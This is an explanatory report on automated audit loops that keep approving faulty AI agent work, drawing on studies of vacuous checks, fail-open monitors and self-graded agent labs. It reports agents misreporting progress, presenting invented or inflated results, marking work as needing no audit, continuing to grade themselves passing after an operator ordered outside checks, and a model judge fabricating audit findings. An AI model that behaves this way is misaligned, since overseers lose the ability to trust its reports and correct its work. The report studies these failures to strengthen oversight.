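# Automated audit loops that keep approving a faulty AI system

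## What is an automated audit loop, and what counts as a false approval?

An automated audit loop is a cycle in which a program (the worker) does some work, an auditor checks the result, and the auditor's verdict decides whether the work goes on. The auditor may be a scripted test, an artificial intelligence (AI) model, some combination of these, or the worker itself. A verdict that lets the work proceed unchanged is a continue verdict. A continue verdict given while a fault is present is a false approval, which some papers call a false accept.

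Loops of this kind have become common in AI systems that run for hours or weeks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes two forms that major platforms now build in. One runs the same prompt again at fixed intervals, and the other has a small separate model judge after every turn whether the work meets a stated condition. These loops often run with nobody watching. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source programs where the code calls a language model and acts on the reply. It found that 48% of the model outputs could steer what the program did next or ran as code themselves, and 73% of those outputs never reached a person.

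A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Text outside this window does not affect the reply unless the surrounding program puts it back, so long-running agents depend on notes and summaries.

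A hallucination is a statement by a model that its input or the facts do not support. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system and places much of the blame on the surrounding program, which had fed the model error messages and stray alerts as if they were ordinary input. Researchers usually treat hallucination as a defect of the model itself. Drift is a gradual shift in a system's behaviour or beliefs away from what was intended, and it can happen even when no single step looks wrong.

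### The parts of the loop

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a materials-research system in which all the parts of an audit loop are easy to see. The system took a question about copper–zinc catalysts from a research proposal to a finished manuscript over several weeks. Its worker is an agent named the Researcher, which plans calculations, writes scripts and runs them on a computing cluster.

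As the worker acts, the system writes a record, which can consist of logs, result files, summaries or memory notes. In MatHarness, the record holds the current goal and plan, the outcome of each experiment, diagnoses of failures, earlier audit findings, and a list of scientific claims, each with a tag (tentative, validated or rejected) and links to supporting files. Fei and colleagues keep the agent's interpretation of the evidence separate from this record. The agent rebuilds its interpretation from the record at intervals, so that it does not keep a belief merely because it held that belief earlier. The rebuilt interpretation can only be as reliable as the record, and in most loops the worker writes a good part of the record.

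The auditor then reads the worker's record, checks the actual state of things, or does both. Suppose an agent writes that sign-ups on a website have risen. An auditor that sees only the agent's text can judge whether the claim is plausible, but one with access to the sign-up database can check whether it is true. The database is outside evidence, meaning evidence that the worker neither wrote nor can alter. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call the auditor a gate and define it as strictly separate from the worker. The gate may not take the worker's transcript as input, and its code must be in files that the worker cannot write. They add that these rules make the gate independent only in what it can access and do not show that the worker and gate make different mistakes, which is a growing concern now that models write both.

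In MatHarness, a separate agent called the Auditor reviews a structured view of the objective, plan, recent actions, evidence and claims. It checks whether the current goal still connects to the original objective, whether the actions help answer an open question, whether the runs match the approved plan, whether evidence supports the claims, and whether the accepted results include speculation. It also sometimes recomputes key results with a different computational engine. Events that trigger an audit include a finished milestone, a proposed change of goal, repeated failures and an attempt to end the run. Fei and colleagues count six material audits, besides the standing recomputation, against 13,679 tool calls by the agents, so one "continue" verdict can cover a lot of work.

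An audit ends in a verdict. The Auditor has seven to choose from:

| Verdict | Consequence for the work |
|---|---|
| Continue | The Auditor has detected no material issue, and the work goes on |
| Validate | The worker must supply a missing test or control |
| Replan | The plan changes but the goal stays |
| Reframe | The goal itself comes up for reconsideration |
| Reject | An unsupported claim is out, or carries less weight |
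| Recover | The work returns to an earlier stable state |
| Escalate | A person decides |

Only the first verdict lets the work proceed unchanged. Its wording, "no material issue is detected", is a weaker claim than "no material issue exists".

One intervention shows the purpose of the Auditor's other verdicts. The draft manuscript's central claim was that the shape of the copper surface determined whether formate molecules drew zinc to the surface or drove it away. The Auditor flagged that the two supporting data points also differed in how densely formate covered the surface, and new calculations at matched coverage overturned the claim before publication. Earlier in the same run, however, the system had widened its research goal to include surface shape, partly because of the switch between attraction and repulsion that the new calculations later explained away. Fei and colleagues present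 the wider goal as a response to evidence rather than as drift, and other observations did support it. But the episode shows how hard it can be to tell a justified change of goal from drift when the evidence for the change has not yet passed an audit.

Other systems use fewer verdicts. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercept each action an agent proposes and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the action permanently and alerts a person.

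The last part of the loop is enforcement, where something has to act on the verdict and block whatever was rejected. In the loop procedure of Bhardwaj and colleagues, only one line can declare the work done, and it does so only if the gate has returned a pass. No condition in the procedure uses the worker's own claim to have finished. Weng and colleagues found no such enforcement in skyvern, a program that operates web browsers. In their tests, its policy check denied a dangerous click on every run, which would have earned a perfect score if the check were evaluated alone, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

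### Counting false approvals

Measuring an auditor requires cases whose true condition is known from another source, for instance because a tester planted the fault. Each case then falls into one of four cells. The 100 cases below are invented, and ten of them contain a fault. "Stop" means any verdict other than "continue".

| | Continue | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 4 (false approvals) | 6 (correct stops) | 10 |
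| Fault absent | 81 (correct approvals) | 9 (false stops) | 90 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty cases that the auditor approves, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The false-stop rate is the share of sound cases that it stops, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The auditor's accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right, here 87 of 100, or 87%.

One line of code that always returns "continue" would approve all 90 sound cases and all 10 faulty ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than that of the auditor that caught six faults. If only one case in a hundred were faulty, its accuracy would be 99%.

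The verdict is nevertheless worthless. Before any audit, the chance that a given case is faulty is 10%. After a continue verdict from the first auditor it falls to 4 in 85, or about 5%, and after a stop it rises to 6 in 15, or 40%. After a continue verdict from the one-line auditor it is still 10%. In general, if a share *p* of cases is faulty, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-stop rate, the chance that an approved case is faulty is

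*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

When *m* equals 1 − *f*, the auditor approves faulty and sound work equally often, so the expression reduces to *p* and the operator learns nothing from the verdict. Always continuing (*m* = 1, *f* = 0) and tossing a coin both have this result. Always stopping is also uninformative, in the sense that the operator learns nothing from a stop that was certain to happen. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect, describes a verifier that refuses everything as safe but useless, and notes that one that admits everything prevents nothing.

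An experiment by Park and Choi came close to reproducing the one-line auditor. Their agent edited a web page to raise the number of simulated sign-ups, and it reported an improvement in every one of 54 cycles. The measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. If a change without a gain counts as a fault, an auditor that trusted the reports would have been right 44% of the time, and one arm of the experiment did in effect accept everything. The only difference between that auditor and the invented one with 90% accuracy is how often faults occur. The study is a pilot with a single agent and a single main task, so the 56% should not be generalized to other settings, but a report that never varies gives no information about whether a change worked, whatever the exact figure.

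Published rates aren't directly comparable when papers divide by different totals. Bhardwaj and colleagues' false-accept rate is a miss rate, which divides by the number of deliberately broken artifacts. Park and Choi divide by the number of approvals when they report that 44% of the cycles accepted by a strong model judge were regressions. For the same auditor in the invented table, the first calculation gives 40% and the second about 5%. The samples can also be tiny. Fei and colleagues used eight cases to compare MatHarness with a plain language model that had no tools and only one turn. MatHarness caught all four planted flaws and passed all four valid cases, while the plain model caught two flaws and passed no valid cases. With four cases of each kind, a single different answer changes a rate by 25 percentage points.

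### When the auditor gives no answer

The table has no column for an auditor that fails to judge, for example because a request times out, a reply comes back empty, or a reference file is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues give this abstention its own verdict, "incapacity", beside "pass" and "reject". They illustrate the need for it with a file that a gate cannot parse. If the worker was supposed to produce the file, the gate should reject the work so that the worker can try again. If the file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt by the worker cannot help, and the loop should halt. The bytes may be identical in both cases, but the designer can record before the run starts who is responsible for the file. Confusing the two cases also distorts the error rate. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed the rule, 84 of 233 planted faults had ended up as "not judged" and were left out of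 that rate.

Every loop needs a rule for what happens when the auditor abstains, even if nobody has chosen one deliberately. When the audit breaks down, a fail-open loop lets work continue, while a fail-closed loop stops it.

Weng and colleagues found a clear fail-open design in Gemini CLI, a coding agent. An optional component uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the component returns "allow". Five of its six return paths allow the action. Two later guards would fail closed on an error, but errors never reach them because the component has already turned them into ordinary approvals. Weng and colleagues counted 146 fail-open gaps in 30 of the 40 programs. They judged only 23 of these gaps technically exploitable by their security criteria, but that count doesn't measure how often the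 gaps let honest mistakes through.

Some audit loops fail open because of how they are structured, meaning the run continues when the auditor fails. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a research agent, sends a summary of the evidence to a judge at decision points, and then stays quiet, steers the agent or reopens the run. Because silence means the run continues, a crash of the monitor would look the same as approval unless something else watches the monitor. If a loop fails closed instead, every auditor outage becomes a false stop, and operators whose work keeps halting for no good reason have a motive to switch the check off.

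### Three failures that look alike

From outside, a loop that keeps running on bad work can be in any of three conditions, and they call for different repairs.

An auditor may simply miss a fault, and the next audit may well catch it.

A loop can stall without any audit taking place. In MatHarness, a scheduler repeatedly restarted a calculation from a damaged file. The calculation exited immediately each time but kept occupying a graphics processor, so a health check that tested only whether the processor was busy would have missed the problem. This was not a false approval, because no auditor had examined and approved the calculation. A stall can be fixed with a timeout or a supervisor, such as the separate scheduler that Park and Choi use to revive dead sessions.

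A corrupted audit, by contrast, runs on schedule and returns "continue", but whatever caused the first false approval is still in place at the next run. Wu describes a governance audit whose summary counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that had crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and the audit printed "all invariants hold". Running that audit more often would have produced more false approvals without detecting any more faults. Repetition helps against an ordinary miss to the extent that each audit has a fresh chance of catching the fault, which a corrupted audit does not have. The rest of this report is about corrupted audits.

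False approvals can arise in several ways. A check can pass because the thing it should examine is absent (a vacuous check), or because the worker supplied the value being tested. A worker's false claim can enter the record and later be used as evidence. Summaries and shared memory can carry an old error into later audits. A model can judge its own work too leniently, and a second model can miss the same errors. The fault can be somewhere the auditor cannot access. The surrounding code can also record an approval when the audit breaks down, or continue despite an instruction to stop.

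## Where has this failure been seen in running systems?

Four published accounts describe faulty work getting past the checks of AI systems in everyday use. In three of them, the authors built or run the system themselves. In the fourth, Park and Choi describe a deployment without naming its owner. None of the four had a second copy of the system running under a different auditor for comparison. Most of the accounts say how people found the failure. They show that it happens outside controlled experiments, but not how common it is, because they are striking cases rather than a representative sample.

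### Six weeks of accepted cycles on a web service

For about six weeks, a consumer web service ran a loop in which one agent set the direction and another did the work. The loop judged its own cycles using only the conversation and analysis each had produced, and it accepted cycles that had come up with a new way of framing the problem. It ran 61 cycles, and all 57 that it evaluated passed. Over the same weeks, the service's recorded arrivals, web traffic, sign-ups, payments and search-engine indexing stayed at zero or flat.

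Many of those verdicts may have been correct under the loop's own rule, since a language model can nearly always produce another framing. But they were false approvals by the standard that matters for a web service, which is whether anybody uses it. The agents recognised the stagnation at some point, but the loop continued. An analysis of the stagnation was itself new, so the loop could accept that too.

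Park and Choi do not say who first noticed the flat figures, which had been in the service's own records all along. The repair changed the acceptance test to check real outcomes and, at the same time, moved it to a separate process with its own access to the data. In the cycles immediately afterward, the agents switched from writing analyses to shipping changes.

Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear from this case which of them mattered. The new test was also easier to pass than it sounds, because while the outcome figures were still at zero, the separate process would accept a saved code change or a live web page as evidence of progress. Agents could therefore pass by shipping something, even if no users came. The reported improvement is in what the agents did, and there are no user figures from after the changes. Park and Choi use the case only to motivate their controlled experiment,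 and it is too weak to support much more than that.

### An assistant with 827 checks

The personal assistant that Wu owns and operates has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs gather material, summarise it and send the results to its user through messaging apps. By 11 June the system had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of individual pieces of code), and a daily audit ran 827 further checks of its rules and settings.

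Wu's 22 incidents date from the weeks between 9 April and 2 June. In each of them, something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for anything from 13 hours to 60 days. They fall into five classes, according to how the error escaped notice:

| Class of failure | Incidents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A standard text tool stopped on an invalid character and took the monitoring script down with it for seven days |
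| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A function looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", two days in a row |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

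The fabrication began when one malformed character caused a request to fail. The error messages went into a store where the next step expected findings from the user's notes. The model was asked to find themes in this material and wrote a confident piece about a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (a company that hosts AI models), which the assistant delivered in a routine digest. The system raised no alarm because each component had worked as designed.

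The backup failure lasted so long because the operating system denied disk access to both the scheduled backup jobs and the tools meant to investigate the failure. Those tools returned empty output, which the assistant recorded as normal. The operators tested and discarded six explanations before they found the denials in the operating system's log.

In a system only about three months old, 67 checks examined nothing and passed every time for months. They made up about 8% of all checks at the end of the study. The daily audit counted all 67 as evidence of good health. The operators discovered the problem incidentally, when they broke something on purpose to confirm that a new check would catch it and the check passed anyway.

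According to Wu, people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent them. The remarks that led to discoveries were ordinary ones, such as "this digest looks shallow". The share may reflect the habits of this particular operator, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output and did no coding during that time. A daily review by a language model also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it made mistakes too, and once reported that a text had been cut off when it had not.

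Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught them. It could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Much of this apparent 100% miss rate follows from how the incidents were selected. An incident qualified only if it had reached production with all the indicators green, so a fault that the audit caught in time could not be among the 15. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, and it applies equally to the audit. The miss rate is therefore less informative than the reason for the misses, which in 12 of the 15 incidents was that nobody had ever thought to check for that kind of fault.

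No independent party has checked the classification. Wu and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, built the system, investigated its failures and sorted them into classes, and Claude drafted the paper. The incident reports are public, so outsiders could repeat the sorting.

### A research system that wrote "no audit needed"

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that takes a research topic through ideas, proposals and experiments to a finished paper. In one robotics project, the agents tried to train a "router", a small program that chooses which of several existing robot-control models handles a task. A scientist agent planned the experiments, a coder agent ran them, and the scientist agent interpreted the results.

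According to a line above the detailed history of this project, the Agon system generated the text to showcase what it can do. The account of how the system misreported its results therefore comes from the system itself. The main part of the paper also mentions a manuscript drafted around invalid results files, which supports the most important episode below. The smaller details appear only in the generated account.

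For the first 22 iterations, the project had no auditor. The scientist agent had written "A0: no audit needed" under the heading for audits in the project's state file. By the time the team added an auditor on 31 May, the agents had spent $579 on computing across four servers. Nineteen sets of runs had produced valid results above zero, and another 19 had a success rate of zero that no agent had investigated. There were no false approvals in this period because there were no audits.

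The auditor then wrote 105 reports over the remaining 124 iterations. According to the account, every report described problems that needed a response.

An auditor that always objects gives the operator as little information as one that always approves, so this record doesn't prove that the auditor was badly needed. The work may really have been faulty all 105 times, which is believable for research code that agents wrote in a hurry, or the auditor might have objected to anything. Testing it on work already known to be sound would help tell which, but the account describes no such test.

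The reports could still have been useful even if their verdicts were not, since another agent can confirm and fix a specific problem such as a stalled run. The verdicts themselves rarely stopped the work. Although the auditor never approved, it halted all work only four times in the whole project. After its other reports, the agents responded and carried on.

The auditor found a problem every time, but it still missed serious faults. The project was meant to find out whether a router could do well by choosing among weaker models, without the strongest one. On 9 June, nine days after the auditor started work, the team noticed that the success rates were implausibly high. The code was quietly switching to the strongest model whenever the router was unsure, and the scientist agent had been reporting the resulting gains as progress. The team had to discard about ten iterations of work. A day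 later, the team discovered that the agents had never finished measuring the best single model, which was the baseline for every comparison. The agents had already written a complete draft of a paper, and none of them had pointed out the gap.

One audit came close to a clean pass. On 2 June the auditor issued the only one of its 105 verdicts below "critical". It concluded that the project had found the best design and needed no further experiments, and that the data had passed all integrity checks. The project then moved on to writing the paper. But more than thirty results files for the winning design contained only placeholders, and the project had met none of the six statistical thresholds that the team had set as a condition for writing. The auditor had confirmed that the folders existed and contained the right number of files, but it had not opened any of the results files. The team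 found out the next morning, when the experiments had stopped and a manuscript was waiting.

Only one of the 105 verdicts was milder than "critical", and it amounted to a false approval. Anyone who had seen nothing but "critical" verdicts would have had good reason to take it as a sign that the work was finally done.

The team gave a single language model the same files and audit report, and told it only that it was taking over the project and should decide the next step. It opened the results files and immediately found that the thresholds had not been met. This suggests that the fault was easy to see for any agent that looked, although the test used only one snapshot, which the team chose because they already knew what was wrong with it. Sun and colleagues blame the division of labour, in which each agent assumed that another had checked the files. The scientist agent also stopped because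 the audit said the work was finished, so the auditor's mistake was not corrected.

A second Agon project, in computational biology, produced only 12 audit reports in 298 iterations. Its agents accepted a formula for judging whether a dataset was large enough without questioning it. The team discovered that the formula contained a wrong constant, which had made every dataset look adequate. Correcting it ended the original plan.

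### Three winning streaks in a self-run software lab

People eventually looked at the Agon project's results themselves, but HIVE, a software lab described in Kantamneni's *Recursive Verification-Surface Collapse in Self-Graded Autonomous Research Systems*, had no person in its ordinary cycle. A directing agent assigned work to about 46 specialist agents, all running on the same model family, to build an app for desktop computers, iPhones and Android phones. One agent graded every cycle against 23 numbered checks. Another counted consecutive passes, and a dashboard and the project's records displayed the count as a sign of good health.

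Three times, a streak of passes covered a serious defect:

| What the checks examined | Length of the streak | What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,688 unit tests | 32 cycles | The program did not build from a clean copy, and its set-up worked only in a text terminal | The first serious trial in a virtual machine |
| Text searches of the source code for required features | 7 cycles | Nobody had ever compiled a mobile app | A search for app files, which found none |
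| Whether the apps built successfully | 4 cycles at the time of discovery | The apps contained almost none of the intended functions | Three cycles in a row had produced an identical iPhone file |

After the second discovery, the agents tried to build both mobile apps. The iPhone build worked, but the Android build failed because a design document from six cycles earlier had left two configuration files as a detail for later. The reviewers had given full marks in every cycle since.

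In the third streak, one specialist agent also abstained. Its job was to run the apps on a simulated phone, but the computer had no phone simulator installed, and from cycle 80 onwards the agent reported that it lacked the software to do its job. HIVE's rules treated this as a correct way to finish a task, so the streak of successful builds continued although no agent had run the apps.

Kantamneni explains all three streaks with Campbell's law, which holds that an indicator becomes less trustworthy the more people use it to make decisions. On this view, each check was at first a fair guide to the lab's health but lost its value because the agents worked to keep the streak going. Since all the reviewing agents ran on the same model and read the same records, adding more of them did not help.

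The evidence fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the checks had never measured what was missing. The unit tests had never covered the full build, and the source-code rules had never required a compiled app. To show that a check lost its value over time, the paper would have to identify a period when the check tracked the condition of the product and a later one when it no longer did, and it doesn't. The checks that the lab added after each failure also worked for what they covered. Once the lab required successful builds, it got apps that built. The mistake in all three cases was to treat a long streak of passes as evidence about parts of the product that the check did not cover.

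On 28 April, Kantamneni told the agents in writing that their self-grading was probably corrupt and instructed them to get at least one verdict per cycle from a system that the lab could not edit. The agents discussed the instruction at length and began to attach a warning label to their results, but they kept giving themselves passing grades. Over cycles 83 to 86, their streak of passes rose from 36 to 40. The agents took 17 cycles to approve an outside check, according to Kantamneni's *Recursive Verification-Surface Collapse in Self-Graded Autonomous Engineering Systems* (2026), a shorter account of the same lab.

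The two accounts differ on some basic facts. The longer one covers about 90 cycles in roughly two weeks, and the shorter one gives more than 100 cycles over about two months. But the longer account dates the start of the cycles to the middle of April, less than a month before the shorter one appeared on 12 May. In the longer account a testing agent found the first defect, while in the shorter one Kantamneni found it by checking the build by hand. This leaves unclear whether the lab could discover its own failure, which is one of the main things a reader would want to learn from the case. According to the shorter account, the case involved one operator, one kind of model and no control group.

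### How exposed are other research agents?

In the accounts that say how a fault was found, a person or process had usually examined what the system produced. Readers noticed odd digests, and the Agon team looked inside the results files. In HIVE, a trial run, a search for app files and a comparison of successive builds revealed the defects. Another system's exposure to this failure depends largely on whether its loop includes such a check and whether that check can stop the work.

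Sun and colleagues compare Agon with other systems that carry out research from idea to manuscript, drawing on a companion survey of 56 autonomous research systems. Most of the full-length systems they discuss run a fixed sequence of stages inside a single feedback loop, which usually ends in a review by another agent. Some newer ones have several loops. One of these, ScientistOne, has a checker that can abort a run or keep an unsupported claim out of the final paper. In the others they compare it with, reviewers can criticise the work but cannot block its release. If this is right, many of these systems could release faulty papers even when the auditor rejects them, because nothing has to act on a rejection. The comparison serves to set Agon apart from its rivals, but Agon's own auditor let a project with empty results files go forward to writing.

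The same paper cites two benchmarks that suggest roughly how often agents give an auditor false information. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that tested older models, a coding agent reported invented or simulated results in 8 of 10 tasks instead of running the experiments. A human-validated model judge detected this by inspecting the code and logs. In DeployBench, from 2026, 97 of 154 failures (63%) happened because the agent chose to stop after confirming a weaker goal than the one the task set.

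None of these four accounts gives a comparable count for loops in everyday use. Such a count would have to include loops that ran for weeks without trouble, which people have little reason to write about, and failures that are still going on. As Wu points out, a collection of silent failures can contain only those that somebody has already noticed, so the longest recorded time before detection, 60 days, may be well short of the true maximum.

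## How can a check approve work it has not checked?

In Wu's assistant, 67 checks examined nothing, so no fault could have changed their verdicts. The most detailed evidence on this kind of failure comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who searched their own software for it and found it repeatedly, including in the program they used to search.

### Passing on an empty file

A vacuous check passes because the thing it should examine is absent. The name comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, where researchers have studied the problem since at least 2001.

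One of the loops that Bhardwaj and colleagues shipped gives the worker a ledger of financial transactions that do not add up and tells it to repair them. The check tested that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. In simplified form:

```
check(ledger):
    if sum of debits != sum of credits: return STOP
    for each transaction in ledger:
        if transaction has no category: return STOP
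    return CONTINUE

worker:  delete every transaction
check:   0 equals 0, and there is no transaction to test
verdict: CONTINUE
```

Deleting the records was therefore the easiest way to make them balance. The worker's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check did not test for deletions, so nothing enforced the rule. The check was in use for three releases.

The check approves a file with no transactions, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. Reading the code line by line doesn't reveal the problem, because debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories. The fix was to record which transactions the worker received and require that all of them still be there. This also catches a worker that deletes only the awkward rows, which a simple test for an empty file would miss.

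Emptiness can also come from the check itself. Another loop had a check for invented court cases, a known problem in legal documents that language models help to write. A citation to an American case names the series of law reports that published it. In "500 F.3d 100", for example, "F.3d" stands for the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, with the volume number before it and the page number after it. The check worked in four steps:

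1. Read a reference file of known series.
2. Build a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file.
3. Search the document for citations that fit the pattern.
4. Compare each citation found with the reference file, and reject the document if any is invalid.

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the check a document citing an invented case, *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*. The reference file did not include the F.3d series, so the search in step 3 found no citations. Step 4 then had nothing to reject, and the document passed even though the check had never compared the false citation with anything.

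Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the check was weakest where it mattered most, because invented citations are more likely than real ones to name a series outside the list. That is plausible when the series itself is invented, but their own example names one of the best-known real series, so part of the problem was that the list was short.

A better check would first find everything that looks like a citation, using a pattern that does not depend on the list. It would then have to decide how to treat a series that is not on the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately treat their reference lists as incomplete, and their checks reject only what the list contradicts. This avoids rejecting real cases that the list omits, but an invented case in an unlisted series would also pass. Their "incapacity" verdict doesn't apply either, because the reference file is present and readable. Someone has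 to look up cases like these.

Knowing about vacuous checks does little to stop people from writing them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues searched the 2,811 test functions that guard their own software, they found 14 that passed on an empty collection. Three were security tests, including one that checked that no tool accepted a file path and still passed after the team had disabled all the tools. An author wrote one of the 14 on a day spent fixing the same defect elsewhere. The first version of the search program also missed a common form of the defect, in which the code collects all violations in a list and then checks that the list is empty.

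### Letting the subject supply the answer

A check can apply a strict criterion to a value that is present and still be worthless if the party being checked chose that value. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation and describe three cases from parts of their system that share no code.

One audit engine required every passing verdict to come with a reason. It checked whether the reason was blank by calling the text object's own function for trimming spaces, which a programmer can write to return anything. An empty text object whose function returned "looks-fine" satisfied the rule, so the loop recorded a pass without an explanation.

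The second case was an installer that tried to add software to whichever copy of Python it found on the computer. Many current systems block this, and the installer then advised the user to run the same blocked command. The installer's test always passed because it used a stand-in for Python that accepted every installation. When the team rewrote the test to cover where the software should go, the old installer failed five of seven cases.

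The third concerned the run's permanent record, which includes the name of the check that issued each verdict. According to the documentation, the engine would determine this name independently, but the code read it from a label that the check could change. A chain of cryptographic hashes protected the record against later editing, but it could not show that an entry had been true when the engine wrote it.

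The remedy in these cases is to take the value from a source that the subject does not control. Testing that the value exists, which repairs a vacuous check, would not have helped because no value was missing. The engine now uses Python's built-in trimming function instead of the object's own, and it takes the name of the check from its own register. For the installer, a realistic stand-in has to refuse whatever a real system refuses.

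These cases show that the defect exists, but not how common it is. Two commercial coding agents found them while auditing a release, and the team reproduced each finding by hand. The cases also differ in how much they should worry an operator. In the first and third, the check controlled the answer, and an ordinary worker in this system cannot edit the check, so exploiting the gap would take a faulty or hostile check, whereas the installer failed without anyone misbehaving.

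### What a score of zero measured

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how often their checks approved bad work by damaging finished files that the checks had accepted, then running the checks again. They used a catalogue of 69 loops for tasks in law, finance, medicine, software and other fields. A script did some of the damage by emptying the file, replacing its contents with blank space or filling it with meaningless text. Five AI agents wrote subtler edits after seeing a task's description but not the code of its check. For example, they kept a contract heading but reversed the obligation beneath it, or renamed a stored "password" to "passwd" so that a search for passwords would miss it.

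The paper's main finding is that 47 checks were vacuous in code that had shipped and passed review. It counts these out of 69 loops in one place and 57 in another. The catalogue has 69 loops, and the mechanical edits covered 57 of them. The other 12 mostly needed software that the package did not include, or had requirements that damage to a single file could not break. The paper gives reasons for leaving out only 11 of the 12.

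Neither base turns the 47 into a share of faulty checks, because it is a count of defects, and one check can have several:

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| Accepted damaged work | 20 |
| Still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported "unable to judge" when it should have rejected | 11 |
| Rejected sound work | 2 |

At most 34 of the 47 are therefore false approvals, and fewer if any of the 14 failed repairs involve checks already counted among the 20. The paper calls all 47 vacuous, but the two checks that rejected sound work do not fit its own definition.

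After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged files. The script had produced 171 of these and the agents 38. The checks did accept all 62 files with harmless edits, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

The zero is still weak evidence that the checks are good. The team had found the defects using the same kinds of damage, then repaired the checks until that damage no longer got through. Repeating the test could confirm that the repairs worked, but a check that passed every case could still accept a kind of damage nobody had tried. The test set was also less varied than its size suggests, because the 171 mechanical cases are the same three edits applied to each of 57 loops, and all three destroy the entire file.

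Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested this limitation. They left the repaired checks unchanged and applied new edits that removed a file's content but kept its structure. The edits produced forms with every field present but blank, documents with headings but no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. The checks accepted 14 of the 60 files (23.3%).

The first count had been 21 of 67. The team examined all 21 and removed seven because the edited file still met the requirement. One task, for instance, required that a set of software tests contain no fixed waiting times, and deleting the contents of the tests does remove the waits. The team made these judgements itself, but published them for others to inspect.

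Ten of the 14 false approvals repeated the ledger defect inside a file. The file existed, but the list in it was empty, so a rule such as "every dataset has an approved licence" passed because there were no entries to check. Three others came from checks on privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements that accepted headings with nothing beneath them. The team had already fixed that fault in a check for operating manuals but had not looked for it in similar checks. Agon's auditor had the same weakness when it counted the results files without opening them.

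The 23.3% is not the miss rate of these checks in ordinary use either. Pooling the old and new edits gives 14 false approvals in 269 damaged files, or about 5%, and a different mix would give another figure. Nobody has measured how often real workers leave an empty file or a hollow document. The same team also wrote the tasks, the checks and most of the edits, and the lead author's company develops the software. Still, the comparison establishes that tests already used to guide repairs cannot also show how good the repaired checks are.

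The measuring program also had a vacuous check. The program could find the checks in only some of the loops, and it dropped the rest without reporting an error. A safeguard against unjustified exclusions used the same lookup, so it missed the same loops. Repairing the lookup raised the number of loops covered from 34 to 57, and the fault in the ledger check was discovered only after that.

### Auditors that invent their findings

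A model judge, unlike a script, can describe a document it has not read. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three defects in each of 150 published papers on medicine and supply chains: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then told the free version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the defects in 60 of the papers.

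| How the model received the papers | Papers | Planted defects | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

With so few cases, the difference between 50% and 60% could easily be chance, but the fall to 2.8% is far too large to be. In the batches of eight, the model reported no difficulty. It returned complete tables of findings with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, but many of the findings were invented. They included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appeared in any of the papers. In one paper that contained the planted phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance".

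These inventions resemble the planted absurdities, which suggests that the model had inferred what sort of answer the researchers wanted and produced more of it. The format of the tables did not distinguish them from genuine audits.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to scale and recommend small batches, but their figures make that explanation doubtful. The model found 15 of 21 defects in the batch of seven papers and almost none in the batches of eight, and one extra paper seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. They contrast "1 to 10 documents" with 48 in their discussion, but by their description of the method, no batch contained 48.

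Some other condition may have changed. The model received web addresses rather than the text of the papers, and the downloads could have failed without notice. Parekh and colleagues name this as the main weakness of the design. Text from earlier batches could also have built up if all six ran in one conversation, but the paper does not make clear whether they did. The experiment therefore shows what this model did when it could not use the documents properly, but not how many documents are too many. Each condition also had only one scored run, and the project began as university coursework.

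Even where the audit worked, the model was better at spotting nonsense than plausible errors. In the first two conditions, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 spelling mistakes and 6 of 12 reversed claims. "Dolphin choir" alone made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers, so the score for nonsense is based on less varied examples than the number of cases suggests.

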